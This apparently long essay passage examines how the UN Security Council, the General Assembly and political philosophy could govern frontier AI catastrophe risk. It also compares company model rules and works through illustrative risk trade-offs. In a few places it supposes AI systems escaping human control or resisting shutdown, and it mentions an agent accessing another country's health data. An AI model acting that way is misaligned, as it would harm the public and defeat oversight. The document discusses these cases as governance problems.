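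His own list of dangers included algorithms that select targets, falsehoods that make peace talks harder, and a race for AI that strains supplies of energy, water and minerals. He said that connecting AI to the systems that control nuclear weapons would be "a recipe for catastrophe". That warning plainly concerns the peace-and-security mandate. The strain on mineral supplies is mostly a question of who gets what, which Habermas would leave to negotiation between the major powers.

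Guterres also repeated his call for a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In 2025 he had asked governments to conclude one by 2026. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that around 100 countries had tried and failed to start negotiations in Geneva the week before the debate. Those talks took place outside the Council, and their failure shows that a UN majority cannot easily get a treaty when important military powers resist.

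### What the Council has adopted

The Council's formal texts deal with AI only in passing or as part of a wider subject. In 2021 it recognized that technology could be a "force multiplier" for UN peacekeepers. The 2024 statement covered science in general, and the September 2026 text was about terrorism. Even the 2025 debate on AI took place under the general agenda item "maintenance of international peace and security", because AI has no item of its own.

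*Aware but Unwired*, a report the Center on International Cooperation published two weeks before the frontier AI meeting, explains why the Council has not gone further. The Council's procedures suit conflicts in which members can tell who did what. With AI, a private company may have built the system, outsiders may not be able to see how it works, and governments may disagree about who is responsible. Members had also done little to work out when AI could meet the test in Article 39.

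The report calls a new Council body or agenda item unrealistic for now, because the permanent members do not agree on one. It recommends adapting existing arrangements, such as by scheduling regular briefings and having UN experts look for AI when they report on particular countries. The Council has since taken a small step in this direction with an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on November 18. The group might give members a shared understanding of the evidence, but it has no authority over any government.

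The difference between discussing AI and making decisions about it also matters in law. The judges in the Tadić case relied on years of Council action on civil wars, and the Council's meetings on AI are not comparable practice. A future court would find that the Council considered AI relevant to peace, but also that two permanent members openly opposed international control of it. The court could hardly conclude that states had agreed to enlarge the mandate.

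### The General Assembly's part

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the two bodies Guterres had recommended. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who assess the evidence so that all governments have the same facts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where every country can discuss how to respond. The Assembly held a launch event in New York that September and scheduled the first full session for Geneva in July 2026.

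China's Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs, Ma Zhaoxu, welcomed the two bodies as "a significant step forward in global AI governance" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). Neither body can give orders to governments, which makes them easier to accept than Council measures but also easier to ignore.

The General Assembly has tried to keep its discussions of civilian and military AI separate. As the Arms Control Association notes, the launch of the Global Dialogue covered social, economic and scientific questions but not the military ones that the Security Council had debated the day before. The Assembly discusses military AI in other meetings.

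Frontier AI does not divide neatly into civilian and military systems, although the division is a sensible way to organize conferences. A civilian company may train a general-purpose model that helps a bank repair its software and could also help an army break into a power grid. If the model escapes control, a civilian accident may become a security crisis. The Scientific Panel could study the accident and the Council could respond to the crisis, but someone would have to pass information between them.

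In September 2026 the Council drew on the Panel's work informally. The Panel published a brief on the July incident shortly before the Council met, and its co-chair, Bengio, then addressed the members. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Council has no systematic way to draw on such work. It relies on the country holding the presidency that month to invite the right person.

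### Agreements outside the UN

The United States and China have also made a deal directly with each other on AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation describes the deal as narrow and counts it among the main developments of the General Assembly's opening weeks in September 2026. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in New York days after Kratsios spoke to the Council.

The deal is consistent with what the Americans told the Council, since they had objected to global governance, not to every agreement with a rival. It also has a precedent in a 1971 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They didn't need the Council for this because each wanted to avoid an accidental war.

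A similar understanding on AI could keep the two leading powers from dangerously misreading each other, but it would do less for other countries. It would not include Australia, whose health statistics an American company's agent had accessed, or the many countries that use American or Chinese models. A deal on incidents would also help only after something had gone wrong, whereas Bengio wanted developers to prove that a system was safe before they trained it.

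Britain is seeking broader agreement through the G20, a forum of major economies that it will lead in 2027. Miliband told the Council that Britain would use the position to seek a single set of global safety standards. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Britain, which first brought AI to the Security Council, is therefore seeking those standards in a forum that cannot bind its members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan still needs the United States and China. In the G20, however, neither can be outvoted or forced to cast a veto.

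## Can peoples with different values agree on preventing AI catastrophe?

In September 2026, almost every government on the Security Council accepted, for different reasons, that people should stay in control of AI. The difference may not matter, since people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. But some such agreements last much longer than others, and political philosophers have tried to explain why.

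### Agreeing for different reasons

John Rawls argued that a free country could stay united through an overlapping consensus while its citizens went on disagreeing about religion and morality. In such a consensus, people accept the same principles, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. As the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) explains, a Catholic might accept liberal principles of justice because of the natural law tradition, while a secular humanist accepts much the same principles on other grounds.

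Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argued that an arrangement based on interests alone depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". His main example was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith, so they tolerated each other only where neither could win. If they had thought toleration was right in itself, it would have survived a victory by either side.

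The difference matters for AI because the balance of power could shift quickly. A government that limits its AI projects only because a rival does the same would have no reason to continue if it gained a large lead. A government that thought reckless development was wrong would still have a reason to hold back.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement. Judges often agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow reason for the decision, without agreeing on any deeper theory of law. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that people in legal disputes who disagree about an abstraction "move to a level of greater particularity". Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also discusses people who agree on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", but disagree about larger questions.

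In an overlapping consensus, people accept the same principle for different reasons. Judges who agree only on a result may not share a principle. Agreement on a result alone is easier to reach, but it gives them less guidance when a new kind of case comes up.

### From citizens to peoples

Rawls extended his theory to international relations in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined representatives choosing fair rules for dealings between peoples without knowing how large, rich or strong their own people was. Kreide explains that liberal democratic peoples first agree on the principles among themselves, and "decent" non-liberal peoples then join the agreement.

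A decent people, in Rawls's sense, has no aggressive aims, respects basic human rights and consults its members through some recognized procedure, although it may have no elections and may favour one religion. His example was Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that reserves high office for Muslims but tolerates other faiths. Its people could accept Rawls's principles on the basis of their own idea of justice, without becoming liberals. His list of human rights is therefore short, and includes life, liberty, some freedom of conscience, property and formal equality, but no right to vote.

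Rawls did not discuss AI, but his method suggests why peoples might agree about it. If representatives did not know whether their country had the world's leading AI companies or no data centres, they would probably want protection against a catastrophe that started abroad. They would also want a fair share of the benefits of AI, in case their country turned out to be poor.

Kreide objects that Rawls lets peoples speak for individuals, so the representatives know what a country's citizens have in common but overlook how much they disagree. This is a problem for agreements on AI, because a government may accept "human control" and mean its own control. A dictator who used obedient AI to watch the whole population would still be keeping it under human control.

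Other critics think Rawls was too generous to decent peoples, since his theory seems to permit oppression. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* replies that a state can use its power to limit differences without being oppressive. Either way, a narrow agreement to prevent mass death would not require liberal peoples to approve of how their partners govern.

The bigger problem is that Rawls excluded what he called outlaw states, which wage aggressive wars or violate basic rights. Russia would have trouble qualifying after its invasion of Ukraine, and many people would exclude China because of its treatment of the Uyghurs. An AI agreement without China would leave out the country that makes the best open-weight models. A modus vivendi may be the most anyone can get with some governments, but it can be worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union limited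 their nuclear arsenals for decades without sharing a philosophy.

### Why survival looks like common ground

People who disagree about what life is for can each find a reason, in their own terms, to prevent mass death, because every way of life needs living people to carry it on. A church needs worshippers, a family needs descendants and a republic needs citizens. Most traditions also have a reason to oppose lasting loss of human control, since they expect people to answer for how they live and govern. An overlapping consensus on AI catastrophe based on these reasons would go a little further than Habermas's shared outrage at atrocities, because it would give people a reason to act before anyone has committed one.

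Religious sources support the argument fairly well. The Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, warns that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of whole regions or even of humanity. It starts from the dignity that God gives each person. The Qur'an compares killing one person unjustly to killing all mankind, and Muslim jurists traditionally count the preservation of life among the basic purposes of the law. In Judaism, saving a life overrides almost every other commandment.

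The Confucian thinker Mencius, writing in the fourth century BC, gave a different kind of reason. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not from a wish to please the parents or win praise. He saw this compassion as the beginning of humaneness. His example does not depend on a god or on individual rights.

Liberals and democrats tend to ask who has authority. One speaker at the General Assembly in 2026 said that "no machine possesses democratic legitimacy." Andy Burnham similarly said that elected governments should shape AI's future.

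Defenders of state sovereignty can reach the same conclusion without mentioning democracy. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China asked AI providers to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws and called for AI to remain under human control. A government that resents foreign interference would see an AI system that nobody controls as an especially bad form of it.

Leaders of different religions have signed a common text on AI. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions signed in Hiroshima in 2024. This looks like an overlapping consensus, but the text is mainly about values such as transparency, fairness and privacy, so it is only indirect evidence of agreement on preventing catastrophe.

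A few people reject the premise of the argument from survival. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders expected an apocalypse and tried to hasten it, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it instead of resisting. Rawls would have set the cult aside as unreasonable, since a consensus only has to include people willing to live with others on fair terms. Sutton's view is harder to dismiss in that way, though very few people hold it.

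A more serious gap is that needing to survive doesn't make survival a people's highest priority. Countries with nuclear weapons all accept some risk of catastrophe to protect their independence or way of life. Their leaders might accept a similar risk from AI if they believed the alternative was domination by a rival.

The argument also starts from each people's concern for itself, so shared interest is enough only where the danger is shared. A rich country might expect its vaccines and hospitals to protect it in an engineered pandemic that devastated its neighbours. Its citizens would need something like Mencius's alarm or the Qur'an's concern for all mankind to care about the neighbours too.

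### What governments and the public have agreed on

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. Because the signatories included the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, the declaration is the best evidence that very different governments can describe the danger in the same words. They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not, and agreed to study the risks together.

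But they also accepted that national approaches might differ, and nobody took on a binding duty. The declaration therefore shows agreement only on an abstractly worded principle. Rawls (1989), in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, answered critics who feared that his idea of an overlapping consensus was "political" in the wrong way. He thought philosophers should first work out a fair principle and then see whether people could support it, and should not design it to suit the groups that already have power. Diplomats usually start by looking for words that everyone will sign. By 2025, American officials were treating existential risk as a distraction, which suggests that at least one country's signature had depended on who was in office.

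Biden and Xi's November 2024 pledge that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons is narrower and clearer. It mainly shows a shared interest, because neither country wants a machine to start a war that would destroy both. The two leaders also gave up little, since neither wanted to let a machine decide anyway. An agreement based on interest can still last if the interest does, and this one should last as long as each country can destroy the other.

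In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that nobody should allow. The call expresses a principle shared by people from many countries, but they signed as individuals, and their governments might not agree. With less than a month left, governments have not made such an agreement.

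Britain's planned Manchester Compact would bring governments closer to a common principle. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
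- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham's immediate worry is that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. His principle of permanent human control could appeal to both liberals and defenders of sovereignty, but so far it is one government's proposal. The guardrails also get harder to agree on as they get more specific. China and the United States could both accept that people should be able to step in, yet still refuse to let each other's experts examine their best models.

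Surveys show that the public is paying attention to AI and is often worried about it. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center report on a survey in 25 countries, found that in the median country 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 16 percent were more excited than concerned. Concern varied widely between countries, with half of Americans mainly concerned but only 16 percent of South Koreans. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 70 percent of people thought AI needed regulation.

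Those figures are encouraging for anyone who wants rules, but people may want rules because of fraud, false news or lost jobs. Neither result measures how many people fear a catastrophe or what they would give up to prevent one.

The 128 speeches that mentioned AI in the 2026 General Debate are evidence of attention but little else, since a leader who wants cheaper access to AI would count the same as one who wants to stop a dangerous training run. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change or human rights, according to the UN News report that allAfrica (2026) carried. Speakers asked who designs the technology, who benefits and who bears the risks.

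### Agreement on the goal, disagreement about the danger

The main objection to an overlapping consensus on AI is that agreeing to prevent a catastrophe settles very little, because almost everyone wants to avoid one. Governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might happen and how much to spend on preventing it, and any rule depends on these judgements.

Climate policy shows that governments can share a goal without agreeing on how to achieve it. In 1992 they agreed in a UN treaty to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, and nearly every country has joined. Global carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. Many governments were sincere enough about the goal, but agreeing on it did not settle which power stations to close.

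The leaders of the two main AI powers describe the danger differently. When they met in Washington in September 2026, Xi emphasized that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The World Internet Conference, in a report led jointly by a Chinese and a Cambridge researcher, considers countries' different levels of development, abilities and priorities an obstacle to cooperation, though it thinks countries share an interest in humanity's long-term safety.

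Even people who want a treaty disagree about where its rules should start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals to regulate AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The strictest starts at 10^21 arithmetic operations and another at 10^25, ten thousand times as many. Some of this gap may matter less than it seems, because a low threshold can be a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. But the proposals also differ on what should happen above the threshold, with some allowing only an international laboratory to build the larger models and some banning the largest altogether.

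Part of this disagreement is about facts, so better evidence could reduce it. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that testers work backwards from results that would convince a sceptical policymaker. For example, a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon would be convincing, so testers should look for a safe and practical substitute. Even if governments agreed on the facts, they would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the costs, which are partly questions of values.

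### Starting with narrow prohibitions

Sunstein's work suggests that governments should stop trying to agree on how dangerous AI is in general and look for particular acts they all want to prevent. Amodei took this approach when he asked the Security Council to begin with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei considers both misuse and loss of control serious enough for the Council, not only for technology or economics ministries.

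A government can support this kind of ban whether it thinks the chance of an attack is one in ten or one in ten thousand, and no legitimate industry depends on making biological weapons. The danger is also fairly specific. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Amodei's view that models without safeguards might soon guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of making such a weapon.

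Governments have agreed on narrow bans before. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons were common in war. They did not need a shared theory of humane warfare to agree on this. It probably helped that few generals thought they needed the weapon.

Trump and Xi's agreement in Washington is a good current example of Sunstein's idea. They set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, although they disagree about the danger and even about what to call the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling these "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and China's State Council calling them "AI incidents". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

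The channel shows that the two governments share an interest in avoiding a dangerous misunderstanding, but also that an agreement can leave much unsettled. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If the two governments cannot agree on what counts as a serious incident, each may fail to report the events the other most wants to know about.

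Amodei's ban has a different weakness. Governments have already agreed to most of it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing these weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 requires states to stop private groups from doing so. A new ban that only repeated this prohibition for AI would add little. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, partly because the treaty had no inspectors to catch it. This supports Amodei's call for verification, which Xinhua reported he made alongside his proposed ban.

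A more useful ban would apply to AI developers as well as attackers. It might forbid companies to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, or require them to protect such a model against theft. This would add to existing law but be much harder to agree on. China and Hugging Face, which both favour open models, could sincerely oppose biological weapons and still object to a rule that might stop people from sharing useful software.

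Governments could start with a smaller group of willing countries, but a ban on catastrophic uses must include countries that don't trust one another. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* makes this criticism of Amodei's broader plans for international cooperation, arguing that if frontier AI is as dangerous as he believes, governance must extend beyond a democratic coalition. It proposes a General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI, which would at least let countries outside the coalition help write the rules.

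Narrow bans fit some dangers better than others. Governments could plausibly extend the pledge on nuclear decisions to all nuclear-armed states, because it covers only one act and doesn't restrict other military uses of AI. They could also ban the release of AI systems deliberately designed to spread between computers and resist being shut down, since hardly any honest developer would want to release one.

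Accidental loss of control is much harder to ban, because no developer sets out to lose control. A rule against it would be like a rule against plane crashes. Regulators prevent crashes partly by licensing aircraft, and Bengio's licensing proposal would treat AI models similarly. Governments would then have to decide how much proof of safety is enough, which would revive their disagreement about the danger.

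## Where does AI safety turn into a choice of values?

When a regulator licenses a medicine, it decides how much harm from side effects to accept for a cure. Licensing frontier AI, as Bengio proposed to the Security Council, would require similar decisions. Tests can help estimate how likely a system is to escape control or help someone make a weapon, but they can't determine what level of risk is acceptable. Setting that level is a problem for a minimal world organization, which may enforce rules that all peoples already accept but may not choose between their values.

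### What is a catastrophe, and how much risk is too much?

The death of a billion people would clearly be a catastrophe. There is no exact number of deaths at which an accident becomes mass death, but governments could pick one without doing much harm. It is harder to agree on what "lasting loss of human control" means. Suppose people gradually let AI systems run courts, armies and public budgets because the systems do it better, until nobody could take the work back. Some would call this a catastrophe even if everyone was healthy and rich, while others would call it a sensible division of labour. They disagree about values, so learning more about the systems would not settle the question.

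People can also agree about the harm and still disagree about the acceptable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that a worker should face on the job. Its limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them is one in 10,000. Death is just as bad for both groups, but workers have some choice about the risk and earn a wage for taking it. With frontier AI, almost everyone is in the public's position, because companies create the risk and most people have no say in it. One government could reasonably demand a very low limit for that reason, while another could argue for a higher one because its citizens are waiting for cures that AI might help find.

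Someone also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning AI systems trained with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. An international agency could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy AI at least as capable as people. This puts the burden on those who want to go ahead, whereas a rule that allowed training until somebody had compelling evidence of danger would put it on the critics. While the science is this immature, whoever has to prove their case will usually lose. The agency would be applying a moral judgement expressed in technical language, and more testing could not show that the judgement was right.

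### The same estimates, different choices

Imagine two peoples, Marland and Tessia, that agree on every estimate about a new AI system. All the numbers here are illustrative:

- If the company releases the system now, its medical discoveries will save 20 million people around the world over the next ten years.
- Releasing it now also creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive.
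- Ten years of testing would remove that risk, but the 20 million patients would die in the meantime.
- If humanity survives, another 100 billion people will be born.

If we count only people alive today, the expected number of deaths from the catastrophe is 8 billion divided by 1,000, or 8 million. That is fewer than the 20 million patients, so release looks better. But the catastrophe would also prevent 100 billion future lives, and how much those count is a moral question. If one future life has *w* times the weight of one present life, the expected loss from release is 8 million + (*w* × 100 million).

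Marland gives future lives a weight of 0.05. Its expected loss is 13 million, which is below 20 million, so it favours release. Tessia gives them a weight of 0.5 and gets an expected loss of 58 million, so it favours waiting.

Neither people has made a mistake. Marlanders may think that sick people have claims on them that people who don't exist yet cannot have, and that nobody is wronged by never being born. Tessians may think that when a person is born matters no more than where. Philosophers have defended both views for decades. Some would also object to the calculation itself, because they think averaging makes a small chance of losing everyone look less bad than it is.

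With these weights, Marland would wait if the risk were above about one in 650, and Tessia would agree to release if it were below about one in 2,900. Between those figures, even perfect information would not end their disagreement. But if the risk were above one in 400, even a people that gave future generations no weight would choose to wait. So a world organization could act without settling the moral question unless the risk was in the disputed range.

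Habermas would normally let each people settle a contested question of value for itself, but here they can't. If Marland allows the release, Tessians face a risk of death that they refused to accept, and if Tessia stops it, Marland's patients die because of a moral view they do not share.

### Who pays for restraint?

A limit on AI training would affect countries very differently. The United States and China would lose the gains from further progress but keep their lead, while a country without advanced models might lose its chance to catch up. Within every country, someone with an untreated disease would lose more than a healthy person.

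A limit can also take away things people already have. Miotti's draft treaty would have banned developing or using systems above the threshold. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 well above 10^24 operations, so in 2023 the ban would have removed a product that millions of people were using.

To offer something in return for its prohibitions, Miotti's draft treaty has governments "collaborate in good-faith" on spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world. But it gives exact figures for the prohibitions and none for the benefits, so a poor country would be giving up something definite for a vague promise. Specifying amounts and recipients would make the deal fairer, but it would also make it the kind of economic bargain that Habermas wanted to keep away from the world organization. The draft also requires governments to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the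 Security Council, so it already combines a security measure with an economic promise.

States may refuse safety rules they consider unfair. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and offered the rest help with peaceful nuclear technology. India considered the arrangement discriminatory and never joined.

The Council could order restraint first and let governments negotiate compensation later, which would keep the two tasks formally separate. But poorer countries would then have given up their main bargaining chip, and richer ones would have little reason to be generous.

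### Is human control an end or a means?

Nearly all governments say that people should stay in control of AI, and there are two different reasons for wanting this. One is prudence. Nobody can yet confirm that a powerful system has good aims, so people need to be able to correct it or switch it off. On this view, people could give up some control once AI had proved more reliable than they are.

The other reason is that self-government is part of how people ought to live, even if they govern badly. Someone who believes this would regret rule by a perfectly benevolent machine, much as people under a wise colonial governor might still want independence.

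Both reasons currently support a working off switch, but they would lead to different policies if the evidence of safety improved. Miotti's agency could lift its ban once it was satisfied about safety. Burnham wants humans *always* to keep control, so no safety test could end that rule. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how well people's lives go, might reject Burnham's rule if giving AI control of hospitals saved many lives.

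A world organization could appeal to prudence, which most peoples share, to justify requiring an off switch for dangerous AI systems. But to make human rule permanent, it would have to take a side on what makes a life or a society good.

### Power in few hands

Restricting frontier AI to a few developers would make it easier for inspectors to watch them and harder for terrorists to steal a model. It might also slow the race between companies. But the remaining developers, or the governments behind them, would have extraordinary power over everyone else.

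This disagreement is partly about facts, since historians and political scientists can study how often powerful institutions abuse their position, and partly moral. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever somebody could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. Anyone who agrees would object to an unaccountable global AI laboratory even if its directors behaved kindly. Someone who cares only about results might accept the laboratory if it prevented enough deaths. A formerly colonized country may well fear a foreign monopoly more than a leaked model, while a country that has suffered terrorist attacks may fear the leak more.

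Habermas's two negative duties cover only the extreme cases. A government that used AI to conquer its neighbours would break the duty not to wage wars of aggression. A company that became more influential than most governments would break neither duty, although many people would consider that much influence a danger in itself.

### Security rules and ideals in the same document

AI companies have had to write rules on many of these questions to guide their models in all sorts of situations. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its rules, called the Model Spec, around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting human agency and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must use good judgement where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI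 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), keeping harm low includes staying within firm safety limits, and supporting human agency means helping people understand their situation and make their own decisions.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new Model Spec with the previous one. He reports that models must actively support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and must flag evidence of misalignment. The company's "red lines" did not change. In the October 2025 version, they include a ban on helping with genocide, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance, and a commitment to protecting people's privacy (OpenAI, 2025).

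Microsoft published a draft code for its own models on September 14, 2026. The code runs to 37 pages and should guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Gibson (*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026) describes its core philosophy as putting people first. Under the code, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (the trade magazine THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

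The table sorts some of these provisions by whether a security body could require governments to impose them on developers.

| Provision | Company | Could a security body require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not help anyone make biological or nuclear weapons | OpenAI | Yes. States must already outlaw such help to private groups. |
| Accept correction and shutdown | OpenAI, Microsoft | Yes, for systems that could cause a catastrophe. |
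| Flag evidence of misalignment | OpenAI | Yes, for the same systems, if governments agree on what to report. |
| Fail a task rather than work around the rules | Microsoft | Only where the rules keep a dangerous system contained. |
| Do not assist persecution or mass surveillance | OpenAI | Persecution, yes, as a matter of basic rights. Surveillance in general, no. |
| Protect people's privacy | OpenAI | No. Peoples balance privacy against other goods differently. |
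| Strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves | OpenAI | No. This is an ideal of how to live. |

Some of these answers depend on the system as well as the rule. A shutdown rule is a security matter when it determines whether anyone can stop an agent able to attack power grids, but hospitals and national regulators should decide whether a surgeon may shut down a diagnostic program during an operation.

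OpenAI limits its models for a reason similar to Habermas's. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

It still contains moral choices, including some that look neutral. Under the 2025 version, a model must do nothing if two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. This treats harm from acting as worse than harm from failing to act, and Marland's patients might disagree with that.

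The company can also change its rules. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 revision moved a rule about controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can override. The practical effect may be small, but a security body could not base an obligation on a text that one company can rewrite whenever it likes.

### Can the line between security and distribution hold?

Sorting provisions in this way assumes that security can be separated from questions of who gets what. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks Habermas draws the line between the two in the wrong place. In *Pluralism and Global Justice* (2011), she argues that genocide is a matter for the whole world because people cause it, it kills on a huge scale, the victims have done nothing to deserve it and often cannot defend themselves, and outsiders could prevent it.

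Lafont argues that some economic rules cause mass death that could be prevented. Her main example is HIV. A 1995 trade agreement gave drug companies twenty-year patent monopolies and, on her account, prevented poor countries from making affordable treatment available. About 3 million people a year were dying of AIDS in the mid-2000s. If the world organization's mandate covers preventable mass death caused by people, she sees no good reason to leave these deaths to bargaining between major powers.

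She also rejects the appeal to negative duties. The duty not to commit genocide only requires people to hold back, but the duty to stop someone else's genocide requires soldiers, money and a willingness to take risks, and outsiders who hold back are part of the problem. Habermas therefore can't exclude economic harms on the grounds that preventing them takes positive action, because stopping genocide does too.

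She also thinks that issues other than war and massacre can provoke worldwide outrage. Thirty-nine drug companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa over cheaper medicines in 2001, after 300,000 people from more than 130 countries signed a petition.

Habermas's main answer is that the world organization lacks the legitimacy to choose economic policies. He also argues that nobody can solve economic problems by using law and force against unwilling states. Lafont replies that the world failed to stop the killing in Rwanda and Darfur because the states that could have helped were also unwilling.

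In a 2007 reply to critics, Habermas gave the world organization a somewhat larger role. The General Assembly would debate principles of justice to guide global domestic politics, including what people need to make real use of their equal rights. Lafont welcomes this, but points out that principles can guide negotiators only if they rule out some policies, and once they do, the world organization is influencing economic policy after all.

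Lafont is right that a death caused by a patent rule matters as much as a death in a war. Habermas has a stronger case on who should write the new rule. A world body could find that a patent system was causing deaths without knowing what medicines should cost or how to pay for research. His distinction might therefore be easier to defend if it separated forbidding a harm from designing an economic system, rather than war from economics. A security body could then forbid the release of a dangerous AI system without having the power to decide who gets the best chips.

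Lafont's argument could also be used against AI restrictions. If an international rule that keeps medicine from dying people can violate their rights, a global ban that delays medical AI might do so too. But her standard applies only to rules that "demonstrably" cause massive violations, and it is hard to demonstrate in advance that an untested system would discover cures or that it would cause a catastrophe.

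### Severity and irreversibility

One way to redraw the line would be to limit the world organization's mandate to dangers that are extremely severe and irreversible. This fits both the reasons people fear AI catastrophe and Habermas's concern with legitimacy. In a democracy, people can accept a bad law partly because a later majority can repeal it, but no majority could reverse human extinction or retake control from AI systems that nobody can stop. A body with weak democratic credentials therefore has its strongest case for acting when waiting could leave people unable to correct a mistake.

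The test is too broad, though. Poverty and curable diseases kill millions of people every year, and those deaths are irreversible. A test based on severity would give the Council authority over all global health policy unless it also required a sudden event or a threat to civilization, and those additions would need their own justification.

It also doesn't account for probability. People can imagine a path from almost any new technology to disaster, so the organization would still need to decide which risks were large enough to count. Restraint can be irreversible too, because patients who die during a ten-year delay can't be brought back, and a global authority with the power to stop AI development might be very hard to dismantle.

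### Negative duty

The organization could instead enforce only duties to refrain from wrongs. This works well for deliberate acts. People can agree that companies should not release a program designed to resist all human control or help terrorists make a pathogen, even if they don't share an idea of the good life. This limit also protects peoples from having to fund somebody else's vision of progress, because it only requires them to refrain from certain acts.

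Its weakness is accidental harm. A developer who trains an unsafe system is exposing other people to a risk, not committing mass murder. There can't be a duty to avoid every such risk, since driving a car endangers pedestrians and most people consider it permissible. The duty has to be not to impose *too much* risk without good reason. To apply it, the organization would have to decide how much risk is too much and whether better medicine is a good enough reason, and these are the questions Marland and Tessia disagree about.

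Lafont's objection applies here as well. Telling a company to stop takes few resources, but checking that every company has stopped would take inspectors, money and cooperation from governments that own no frontier AI.

### What peoples could reasonably reject

A third approach is to ask whether any one people could reasonably reject the proposed rule. The idea comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued that an act is wrong if others could reasonably reject every principle that would justify it. Scanlon was writing about individuals, so applying the idea to peoples extends it.

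This approach takes account of the burdens a rule imposes, which the other two largely ignore. Requiring that people be able to shut down the most dangerous systems is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, so a government would struggle to object reasonably. Most other countries could reasonably object to a permanent cap that let today's leaders keep their advantage, though the cap might become acceptable if it guaranteed everyone access to the medical results. If the risk from a new system were above one in 400, Marland could not reasonably object to waiting, because waiting would be better even for the people alive now.

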